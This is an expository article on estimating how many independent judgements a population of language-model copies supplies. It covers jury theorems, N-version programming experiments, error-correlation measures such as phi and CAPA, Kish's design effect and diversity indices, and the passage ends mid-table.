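# Measuring how many independent agents a population of AI model copies contains

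## What counts as an independent agent

A large language model is a program that produces text, and everything it has learned is stored in a fixed list of numbers called its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run as many copies of the program as their hardware allows. A thousand copies can vote on one question, check one another's work or fill a thousand posts in an organisation, but they may supply fewer than a thousand independent judgements. Researchers estimate the number of independent judgements in several ways, and most of the estimates are far below the number of copies. The estimates often disagree, partly because "independent" can mean more than one thing.

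### How one model becomes many agents

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because an early pick affects everything after it, two copies with the same weights and the same prompt can write quite different answers.

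A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The routine raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, they have about 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5, and about 60% and 40% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the routine always picks the most likely token. Even then, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services do not reliably return the same text twice. Some models no longer offer this control. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model ignores any temperature a user sets.

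Temperature changes how much the copies' answers vary, but it doesn't give any copy its own distribution. When all members of a team receive the same prompt, the team is, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) put it in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, "N samples from one predictive distribution".

A persona prompt assigns the copy an identity, anything from "you are a retired nurse" to a full biography. The weights stay the same, but the added text shifts the probabilities at every step, so two copies with different personas sample from different distributions. Only an experiment can show how different those distributions are. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, define an agent by its configuration: the underlying model, the prompt or persona, the sampling settings and the tools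 it can use. By that definition, a new persona or access to a calculator is enough to make a new kind of agent, whether or not it makes different mistakes from the old one.

Research on the question keeps returning to four kinds of population.

| Population | What the members share | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one model | Weights and prompt | Random draws |
| Persona-prompted copies | Weights | Persona prompts and random draws |
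| Mixed-model teams | The task, and probably much of the training text | Weights, developers, training methods |
| Human groups | Language, schooling, whatever evidence is public | Brains and life histories |

Human groups are the yardstick, but an imperfect one. People also read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks, so no real group in the table is fully independent.

### Why the number matters

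Votes show most plainly why it matters how many agents are independent. Nine independent judges should very rarely all give the same wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority label of 100 human annotators. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Kohli concedes that some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some "errors" may only be departures from the more popular reading, but the rate is still hundreds of times higher than for independent judges. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent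 ones, even though they came from different models, and copies of a single model have more in common.

The same problem arises when one agent reviews another's work. Suppose one in ten of the programs an agent writes contains a serious bug, and a second agent reviewing them misses one in ten of those bugs. If the two agents' oversights are independent, one program in a hundred is released with a serious bug. If the reviewer is a copy of the writer and misses exactly the bugs the writer missed, the figure stays at one in ten, and the review only makes people more confident in the programs.

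The number of independent agents also affects what an organisation gets for its money. Yang and colleagues report that two agents with different configurations could match or beat sixteen identical ones on their benchmarks. An organisation that hired the sixteen would pay eight times as much for no better work. Identical agents also share the same flaws, so they are more likely than ordinary employees to all make the same mistake at the same time.

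Researchers usually express the number of independent agents in a population as an effective number, which is the size of an ideal population of fully independent or fully distinct members that would score the same as the real one. The idea comes from survey statistics. A pollster who interviews five people in one household learns less than one who interviews five strangers, because members of a household resemble each other, and statisticians have a standard correction for this. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) treats repeated answers from one model to one question like interviews within one household. An effective number depends on how the population is scored, so the same population can have an effective number of two by one score and twenty by another.

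### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for large groups goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. The setting is a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, which a group decides by majority. In the modern statement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, the theorem has two premises:

- **Competence.** Every voter is correct with the same probability p, and p is greater than 1/2.
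- **Independence.** Whether one voter is correct has no statistical bearing on whether the others are.

If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability p, above one half, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. It approaches 1 because the votes behave like repeated tosses of one biased coin, so in a large group the share of correct votes settles near p. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 90.1% with nine, and more than 99.99% with 101.

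The premise of independence fails. A secret ballot makes votes causally independent by stopping voters from influencing one another, but the votes can still be wrong together if something influences all of them, such as the same lying witness, textbook or noisy room. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that when jurors share one body of evidence, adding more of them raises the probability of a correct verdict only to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

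One possible way to restore independence is to hold the common causes fixed. Among cases with the same evidence, jurors who do not talk to each other may well err independently. But the competence premise then fails in cases where the evidence is misleading, because each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, since conditions that secure one premise tend to undermine the other.

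Copies of a language model fit this picture closely. They share weights, which hold everything the model learned in training, and repeated samples also share the prompt. On a given question, or item, the copies err independently around the model's average answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each answer against the model's average on the same item in the same run, and found correlations between teammates of −0.010 to +0.032, which are close to zero. But the copies share that average, so they also share any error in it. This shared error is called the item-level error, and voting among the copies can't remove it.

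*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) models voting by giving each item a hidden success probability that applies to every call on that item. The benefit of adding copies then depends on how those probabilities vary across items. In a made-up example, a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time overall. Each copy is right with probability 0.8 on 80% of the items and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%. A majority vote of three copies is right 76% of the time, compared with the 78.4% Condorcet's formula gives for three independent votes that are each right 70% of the time. As more copies are added, accuracy levels off at 80%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the first group of items and wrong on the second.

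Suppose a model has the same 70% average accuracy, but is right with probability 0.95 on half the items and 0.45 on the other half. A vote among three copies then scores 70.9%. Adding more copies lowers accuracy towards 50%, because the wrong answer is slightly more common on the harder half and a larger vote picks it more reliably. Testing a single copy would not distinguish this model from the previous one. Bay and Yearick state the general rule that a vote among samples of one model converges on that model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. The rule also holds when there are more than two possible answers.

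### Knight and Leveson's test of independent programs

Software engineers met this problem decades before language models. In the late 1970s, some of them proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority output counts as correct. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption directly.

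Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for the same simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a single shared set could have filtered out faults that the programs had in common. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and Knight and Leveson compared every output with that of a trusted reference program.

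Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that none fails is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). A similar sum gives the probability that exactly one fails, and subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail together. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that this would happen on about 127 of a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such cases, about a hundred standard deviations more than expected, including two in which eight programs failed together.

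The shared faults were mostly subtle. The specification called for comparing angles, but four programmers compared their cosines, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Nobody copied these mistakes. Programmers with ordinary training, at both universities, went wrong on the same hard parts of the problem.

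Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim concerned only one application, and they wrote that the method might still work, but less well than the theory of independent failures predicts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), and their results support both points. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. That gap looks narrower than the one in 1986, but a single program with 10,469 failures inflates the expected figure, which would be roughly 30 without it. Most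 of the shared failures occurred because many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. This drop is a little less impressive because the one bad program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound partners outvote it. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, which is also the number of coincident failures among the programs in each of the three languages taken separately. So voting removed the failures that only one program had, but the common fault remained wherever two members of a trio had it.

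### Different errors, different outputs, different behaviour

In the same experiment, there were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Someone comparing the text of a Rust program and a Pascal program would have rated them as highly independent, but someone comparing the failures would have counted each of these 81 pairs as one program. It therefore helps to split the question "are these agents independent?" into three.

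One test of independence is whether agents make different errors. Using items with known answers, a researcher computes the error correlation, the degree to which two agents err on the same items beyond what their error rates alone would produce. This correlation is used to calculate one kind of effective number, effective votes. It can't be computed if either agent makes no errors. Ron and colleagues could not compute it for 615 of their cross-language pairs because at least one program in each pair never failed. The method also can't be applied to poems, opinions or business plans, which have no answer key.

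A researcher can test whether agents produce different outputs by comparing their answers or texts with each other, without an answer key. The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of items on which two agents give different answers. For longer texts, measures such as the Vendi score convert similarity scores into an effective number of outputs. Varied output is useful for brainstorming, but it is weak evidence that the agents make different mistakes, because the same mistake can be written in many ways, as the Rust and Pascal programs show.

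The third question is whether the agents behave in consistently different ways, such as one being more cautious or generous than another. Answering it requires more than one round of observation, however many agents take part.

Two hypothetical large populations play a game in which each agent either cooperates or refuses. In the first, all agents are alike, and each cooperates with probability 0.7, making a new, independent choice every round. In the second, 70% of the agents always cooperate and 30% never do. In the first population, two agents drawn at random make different choices in a given round with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. In the second, they make different choices if one of each type was drawn, which has the same probability. Observing ten or a hundred agents for one round would not distinguish the populations either, because each pattern of choices is equally probable in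 both.

A second round is enough to tell the two populations apart. Agents in the first population change their choice 42% of the time, while agents in the second never do. After ten rounds, only about 3% of the first population has cooperated every time, compared with 70% of the second. A manager who dismisses every agent that refused in round one would therefore eliminate refusals in the second population but leave the refusal rate in the first unchanged.

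Repeated samples of one model are independent draws from the same distribution, so asking copy 17 a question again is no different from asking copy 18. Frequent disagreement among such copies suggests that the model's answers vary widely, but it isn't evidence of stable differences between the copies. Persona prompts or long separate work histories might produce stable differences. To find out, a researcher has to observe each agent repeatedly and compare the variation between agents with the variation within each one.

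### Three agents and ten items

This example uses invented data to compare the measures on the same answers. Three agents, A, B and C, answer ten yes-or-no items. A cross marks an error.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | | | | | | | |
| B | × | × | | × | | | | | | |
| C | × | | | × | × | | | | | |
| Majority | × | × | | × | | | | | | |

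Each agent is wrong on three items out of ten. The majority is wrong on items 1, 2 and 4, which is also three out of ten, so voting is no more accurate than using a single agent. If three agents with the same error rate were independent, their majority would be wrong 21.6% of the time, because all three would be wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189.

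The majority's accuracy depends on which items the errors fall on. If the nine errors fell on nine different items, the majority would never be wrong. If C erred on items 3, 4 and 5 instead of 1, 4 and 5, the majority would be wrong on items 1, 2, 3 and 4, making the vote less accurate than any single voter. Yet the pairs of agents would share fewer errors: two for A and B, one for A and C, and one for B and C, for a total of four, compared with five in the table above. Effective votes are calculated from this overlap between pairs, which does not fully determine how a vote turns out.

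## Counting independent votes from shared errors

To calculate effective votes, a researcher compares every pair of agents, averages the results, and converts that average into a number of independent votes. There are several ways to compare a pair, and they can give quite different results for the same two agents.

### Comparing two agents

The weakness of the disagreement rate is that it depends on the agents' accuracy. Suppose two agents are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Since a yes-or-no item has only one wrong answer, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 82% of the items. Two independent agents that are each right half the time agree on only 50%. By raw agreement, the first pair looks much more alike, although the errors are independent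 in both pairs.

Accurate agents also have little room to disagree. If two agents each err on 10% of yes-or-no items, they can disagree on at most 20%, so their agreement must lie between 80% and 100%. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on 82%, near the bottom of that range.

The phi coefficient corrects for this by comparing the errors two agents share with the number they would share by chance. Write each agent's record as a column of numbers, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two columns:

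φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and p₁₂ is the share of items on which both agents err. Phi is 0 if the errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and 1 if the agents err on exactly the same items. In the three-agent example above, A and B each err on three items out of ten and share two errors, so phi is (0.2 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.52. B and C have the same phi, while A and C share only one error and have a phi of 0.05.

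Phi can't reach 1 when the error rates differ. If one agent errs on 10% of items and another errs on 30%, including every item the first gets wrong, phi is 0.51. A moderate value can therefore mean that two agents' errors overlap as much as their error rates allow.

On items with more than two options, two agents can both be wrong and still disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer on the items both got wrong. If models picked among the wrong options at random, this rate would be 1/3 on four-option questions and 0.127 on one of the paper's question sets, where most items have ten options. These baselines are probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two unrelated agents that misread a question will often pick the same one. The rate also doesn't measure how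 often the agents err together, so two agents that are both wrong on only one item score 100% if their answers to it match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine these ideas in a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The term c_obs is the observed agreement. A language model assigns a probability to each option, and c_obs is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. To compute it, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products for each item, and average over items. The term c_exp is the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

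c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × m

p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and m is the average over items of 1/(number of options − 1). The first product is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both give the same wrong answer, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means less often. Goel and colleagues recommend dropping the second product for free-form answers, because two independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer.

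If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, a comparison of top answers would count this as full disagreement, although the models are nearly identical. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem. Using each model's own accuracy to calculate chance agreement also matters. Two models that are right on 20% and 80% of yes-or-no items would agree on 32% by chance, so if they agree on 50%, they are more alike than chance predicts, with a score of 0.26. Older measures that assign both models the pooled accuracy of 50% would put chance agreement at 50% and the score at 0.

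When only the final answers are known, a researcher can still compute CAPA by giving each chosen answer a probability of 1. On yes-or-no items, CAPA then equals phi if the two agents have the same error rate. With more options, CAPA and phi can differ. If the ten items in the running example had four options each, A and B would still both be wrong on items 1 and 2, but they might choose different wrong answers, which would lower CAPA without changing phi.

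| Measure for A and B | Same wrong answers on items 1 and 2 | Different wrong answers on items 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80% | 60% |
| Phi | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when both err | 100% | 0% |
| CAPA | 0.58 | 0.17 |

Goel and colleagues reject phi because two models that are always wrong in different ways shouldn't count as similar. Kohli prefers phi to chance-adjusted agreement scores because the formula for effective votes requires an ordinary correlation. CAPA is better for checking whether two models make the same mistakes, while phi gives the variance of the number of wrong votes. But phi is a little pessimistic in an election with several options, since wrong voters who disagree split their votes.

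### From correlation to a number of votes

Suppose k agents answer the same items. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of every two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error comes from a table with k rows and k columns that lists the covariance of every agent with every other. Add up all the entries and divide by k². The k entries on the diagonal are each σ², and the other k(k − 1) entries are each ρσ², so

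variance of the average = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For n independent agents, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent agents whose average would be just as precise:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

n_eff equals k, the number of agents, when ρ is 0, and falls to 1 when ρ is 1, however large k is. For any ρ above 0, n_eff approaches 1/ρ as the team grows but never exceeds it.

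| Correlation ρ | 3 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.94 | 9.17 | 23.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 7.69 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

When the correlation between agents' errors is 0.4, growing a team from ten agents to a thousand adds only about a third of an independent vote. At 0.01, most of the added agents still contribute very little, but the limit on the number of independent votes is far higher. Once a team has more than a handful of members, the correlation matters much more than the number of agents.

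In the running example, the three values of phi average 0.365, so the three agents are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.365) = 1.73 effective votes. Adding more agents of the same kind could never raise the total above 2.74.

The value of n_eff can exceed the number of agents. If the three agents' nine errors in the example fell on nine different items, each phi would be −0.43 and n_eff would be 21. Exactly one agent would be wrong on nearly every item, so the share of wrong votes would vary as little as it would with 21 independent agents.

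The formula therefore measures how steady the average is, and a steady average doesn't guarantee an accurate majority. In the altered example from the previous section, where C erred on items 3, 4 and 5, the average phi falls to 0.21 and n_eff rises from 1.73 to 2.12, but the majority is wrong on four items instead of three.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out how accurate an unlimited team could become under one particular model of shared error. On each item, every language model gets a hidden score, which mixes a factor common to all of them with noise of its own, and the model errs if its score falls below a threshold. If α is the accuracy of each model and r is the correlation between hidden scores, then even the best possible way of combining infinitely many answers leaves an error rate of

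Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √r)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For models that are each right 90% of the time, with r = 0.5, this floor is 3.5%. The phi between two such models is about 0.25, which puts the ceiling at four effective votes. Yet a majority of only three independent agents with the same accuracy would be wrong just 2.8% of the time. The infinite team does worse because its errors pile up on the items where the common factor is bad, and on those items most of its members are wrong at once.

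### Clustered surveys and dependent experts

The formula comes from survey statistics. Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965, as Kalton, Brick and Lê recount in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*. The design effect is the variance of an estimate from a real survey divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

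If interviewers visit clusters of b people, such as villages or blocks, and answers within a cluster have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (b − 1)ρ. A survey of 1,000 people in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.05, has a design effect of 1.45, so it is about as precise as 690 independent interviews. Kish arrived at the formula largely by intuition. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri later derived it in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (1999), using a model in which answers have correlation ρ within a cluster and none between clusters. They concluded that the formula is conservative, meaning it is more likely to overstate the effect of clustering than to understate it.

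A team of agents corresponds to a single cluster, so b becomes k and the effective sample size becomes n_eff. Adding copies of the same model only enlarges that cluster, so n_eff has a ceiling. A survey usually has no such ceiling because a pollster can add clusters, for example by going to another village.

Kalton and colleagues warn that a design effect applies to one estimate in one survey. A planner shouldn't simply reuse it elsewhere, because the same households may be very alike in income but hardly alike in their number of children. Similarly, the number of effective votes depends on both the team and the set of items, so a team might supply five effective votes on arithmetic and fewer than two on medical questions.

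Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached a similar conclusion about expert advice in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They considered several sources that estimate the same unknown quantity, with errors that follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number "tend to be remarkably low". If all the sources are equally precise and equally correlated, the best way to combine them is a plain average, and Kish's formula gives the equivalent number of independent sources.

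The result surprised people in the field. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) tried to make it intuitive by asking how much one more expert contributes if that expert's opinions correlate with those already collected. Such an expert usually contributes very little. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, applied the idea to machine learning, where the "experts" are trained programs. Jacobs could calculate the equivalent number of independent experts exactly in some cases, but could only find upper and lower limits in others.

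### When some pairs are more alike than others

The derivation above assumed that every pair has the same correlation, which is never true of real teams. This matters less than one might expect for a plain average, because its variance depends on the sum of all the entries in the covariance table. That sum doesn't change if some pairs are more alike and others less, as long as the average stays the same. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) gives an exact version of this result for the predictions of professional economic forecasters. The benefit of averaging more of them depends only on the average spread of their errors and the average dependence between them. A crowd with unequal correlations therefore behaves like one in which every pair has the same correlation.

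A second version of the effective number depends on whether the similarity is spread thinly over the whole team or concentrated in a group of near-duplicates, which the average correlation does not show. For k agents, the correlations between all pairs form a table with k rows and columns and 1s on the diagonal. This table has k numbers called eigenvalues, which add up to k. Each is the variance of a weighted combination of the agents' errors, where each agent's errors are first rescaled to variance 1 and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the largest variance that any such weighting can produce, and the effective number is k/λmax.

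With independent agents, every eigenvalue is 1 and k/λmax equals k. With identical agents, the largest eigenvalue is k, the others are 0, and k/λmax equals 1. The eigenvalues in the running example are 1.76, 0.95 and 0.28, so k/λmax is 1.70, slightly below the 1.73 from Kish's formula. k/λmax can never exceed the result of Kish's formula, because Kish's formula uses the variance for equal weights, and λmax is the maximum variance over a set of weights that includes equal weights.

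The two counts can differ widely. For example, a team might have ten agents, five of which always make exactly the same errors while the other five are independent of everyone. Ten of the 45 pairs have correlation 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.22 and Kish's formula gives 3.3 effective votes. The largest eigenvalue is 5, so the eigenvalue version gives only 2. Most people would say this team contains six distinct agents, and neither number is close to six. Kish's formula describes a plain average, in which the five duplicates hold half the weight. The eigenvalue version depends only on the biggest bloc, not on how many independent agents are outside it.

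Someone who noticed the duplicates could give them one vote between them, and the result would be as precise as one from six independent agents. A low effective number can therefore reflect a poor way of counting the votes as well as a shortage of independent judgement. But reweighting helps only if some agents are more alike than others, because otherwise there is no bloc to give less weight. Kohli calculated the effective number with and without reweighting for the panel of nine models and got almost the same result, which suggests that no single clique caused the low count.

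### The error that all copies share

For copies of one model, the correlation has a simple source. Fortuna and Bertalanič studied rough numerical estimates, the kind for which being right to within a factor of ten is respectable, and measured each error in orders of magnitude. An answer ten times too large has an error of +1, and one a hundred times too small has an error of −2. They split the error of answer k to item j into three parts:

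error = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

The overall bias μ is the model's average error over all items. The item-level error cⱼ is the difference between the model's average error on item j and μ. The residual uⱼₖ is the remaining error, specific to one draw. Two copies share μ and cⱼ but have different residuals.

In an invented example of how this affects a team, a model estimates three quantities with average errors of +1.2, +0.2 and −0.8. The overall bias is the mean of these, +0.2, and subtracting it leaves item-level errors of +1, 0 and −1. Individual answers scatter around each item's average with a standard deviation of 0.5.

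If one copy's error is +1.6 on the item with an average error of +1.2, the next copy's expected error on that item is still +1.2, because its residual is a fresh random draw. The copies are therefore independent given the item. But if you don't know which item they are working on, an error of +1.6 makes it very likely that it is the one the model overestimates, so the next copy's answer will probably be far too high as well. Over the whole set of items, the copies' errors are strongly correlated.

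Let A be the variance of the item-level errors and B the average variance of the residuals. The correlation between two copies over items is

ρ = A / (A + B)

In the example, A is 0.67 and B is 0.25, so ρ is 0.73. The expected squared error of an average of N copies is μ² + A + B/N, because averaging cancels only the residuals. This error is 0.957 for one copy and 0.715 for thirty, and it approaches μ² + A, which is 0.707, as N grows.

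Taking the median, or dropping the extreme answers before averaging, doesn't remove a shared error, because adding the same amount to every answer shifts the result by that amount. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the floor does not apply to methods that use other information. Someone with an answer key for similar items could learn that the model tends to guess too high and correct for it, or could change the agents themselves.

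The formula for ρ does not include the overall bias. If a team overestimates everything by a factor of ten, with independent scatter on top, its correlation is 0 and its effective votes equal its head count. As the team grows, its average converges on an answer ten times too large.

Whether agents count as independent given the item also depends on what else the researcher holds fixed. The near-zero correlations that Fortuna and Bertalanič found between teammates hold only within a run. When they measured answers against the item's average over all runs, the correlation for one model rose to 0.65. Some of that model's runs had used a different version of the prompt, which shifted all of a team's answers away from that average in the same direction. A researcher who pools data from several prompts can mistake a difference between prompts for dependence between agents.

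The same reasoning works for items that are simply right or wrong. As in the voting examples earlier, give each item a hidden probability q that a copy answers it correctly, and write q̄ for the average. Two copies then have correlation

ρ = (variance of q over items) / (q̄(1 − q̄))

On yes-or-no items, this is also the CAPA score of two copies of one model. A model compared with itself therefore does not automatically score 1, and it scores 0 if it is equally likely to be right on every item.

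Here are four imaginary models, including the two from the earlier discussion of voting.

| Chance that one copy is right | One copy | ρ | Ceiling on effective votes | Very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every item | 70% | 0 | None | 100% |
| 0.8 on 80% of items, 0.3 on the rest | 70% | 0.19 | 5.3 | 80% |
| 0.95 on half the items, 0.45 on the rest | 70% | 0.30 | 3.4 | 50% |
| 1 on half the items, 0.7 on the rest | 85% | 0.18 | 5.7 | 100% |

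The third model is the hardest case for the measure, because each added copy raises its effective votes, from 1 towards 3.4, while the accuracy of the vote eventually falls to 50%. The count is correct in the sense that the average of many copies is steadier than one copy, but on half the items that average settles on the wrong answer.

The last row shows a different problem. Its model is the first one with added easy items that every copy gets right. The copies haven't changed and a large vote is still perfect, but the ceiling has fallen from infinity to 5.7 because the items now differ in difficulty and errors gather on the harder ones. Any two test-takers, however unrelated, would show some correlation in their errors for this reason. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore treat ρ as a description of a model on a particular set of items.

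Kohli tried to separate the two effects by sorting the sentence pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed and shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. Correlation that remains after the shuffling is due to difficulty, and the rest needs another explanation. But the method depends on how well human disagreement measures difficulty. Items that humans find easy and language models find hard would still count as evidence of a shared flaw in the models, which may or may not be what a researcher wants.

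### Why random guessing raises the count

An agent that answers by tossing a coin makes errors that are independent of every other agent's. Adding it to any team therefore lowers the average correlation between members' errors, so the formula gives a higher number of effective votes.

Replacing agents with random guessers can raise n_eff without making the majority vote more accurate. Nine identical agents that are right on 80% of yes-or-no items supply one effective vote (n_eff = 1). If four of them are replaced with agents that answer at random, ten of the 36 pairs still have correlation 1 and the others have 0, so n_eff rises to 2.8. But the five remaining identical agents outvote the four guessers on every item, so the majority's answers don't change. If six of the nine guess, n_eff rises to 5.4 and the majority's accuracy drops to 73%. If all nine guess, n_eff reaches its maximum of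 9 and the majority is right half the time.

Real agents seldom guess outright, but anything that makes a copy noisier has a milder version of the same effect. In the example with three quantities, suppose that a higher temperature or a confusing prompt doubles the scatter of the answers but leaves the item-level errors unchanged. B rises from 0.25 to 1, and ρ falls from 0.73 to 0.40. The effective votes of thirty copies rise from 1.36 to 2.38, but the team's expected squared error also rises, from 0.715 to 0.740. The copies are more independent only because each has more error of its own, most of which averaging removes.

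For this reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that a change has reduced the shared error only if A falls and the team's answers improve. They never take a lower ρ alone as evidence of diversity. For votes on right-or-wrong items, the equivalent precaution is to report the accuracy of single agents and of the majority alongside the effective votes. If n_eff rises while the members become less accurate and the majority does no better, the rise is probably noise.

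### Why an average hides rare joint failures

A high count does not show that the population is safe. Correlation averages over all items, so a rare event that affects every agent barely changes it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe shared errors using a hidden switch that is off for most questions. When it is on, many agents become much more likely to give the same wrong answer, and a majority vote selects that answer even if a minority has the right one.

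Suppose 30 agents normally err independently on 10% of items, but all fail together on one item in a thousand. Each agent's error rate is then 0.1009. Two agents both err with probability 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.01099, compared with 0.01018 for independent agents with the same error rate. Dividing the difference by the variance, 0.0907, gives a correlation of about 0.009. Under the formula, the team has about 24 effective votes out of 30, which is likely more than any real team of language models would have.

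With 24 independent agents of that accuracy, more than half would be wrong on roughly one item in ten million. The actual team fails unanimously on one in a thousand, about ten thousand times as often. This may not matter for a team that sorts photographs, but for a team that checks whether a program is safe to release, these joint failures make up nearly all of the risk, and no agent disagrees to signal the error.

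The eigenvalue version doesn't help, because it uses the same small correlations. A more informative method is to count the items on which no agent erred, one agent erred, two erred and so on, and compare those counts with what independent agents would produce. Kohli did this for the nine models and found that all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent agents would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

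However, a researcher can count only the joint failures that occur in the test. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items, so 200 items are enough to estimate an average. But a set of 200 items has an 82% chance of containing none of the joint failures in the example above, and a set of 1,000 has a 37% chance. It takes about 3,000 items to be 95% sure of including at least one.

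## Counting distinct outputs from similarity scores

Without an answer key for calculating effective votes, researchers can compare the agents' outputs with each other to estimate how many are distinct. Most of the formulas come from ecologists, who face the same problem when they describe how varied the species in a forest are.

### Hill numbers

Suppose ten copies of a model each propose a small business. Six suggest a bakery, two a café, one a bicycle repair shop and one a tutoring service. That makes four ideas, but these copies are less varied than a population that splits evenly among the four. In 1973 the ecologist M. O. Hill published a family of formulas that convert the shares of the types into an effective number of types. If type i has share pᵢ, the Hill number of order q is

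D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + p₃^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

Higher orders give more weight to common types. At order 1 the formula divides by zero, but as the order approaches 1, the result approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess the type of a randomly chosen item.

| Order q | What the formula becomes | Effective number of business ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of types | 4 |
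| 1 | Exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 2.97 |
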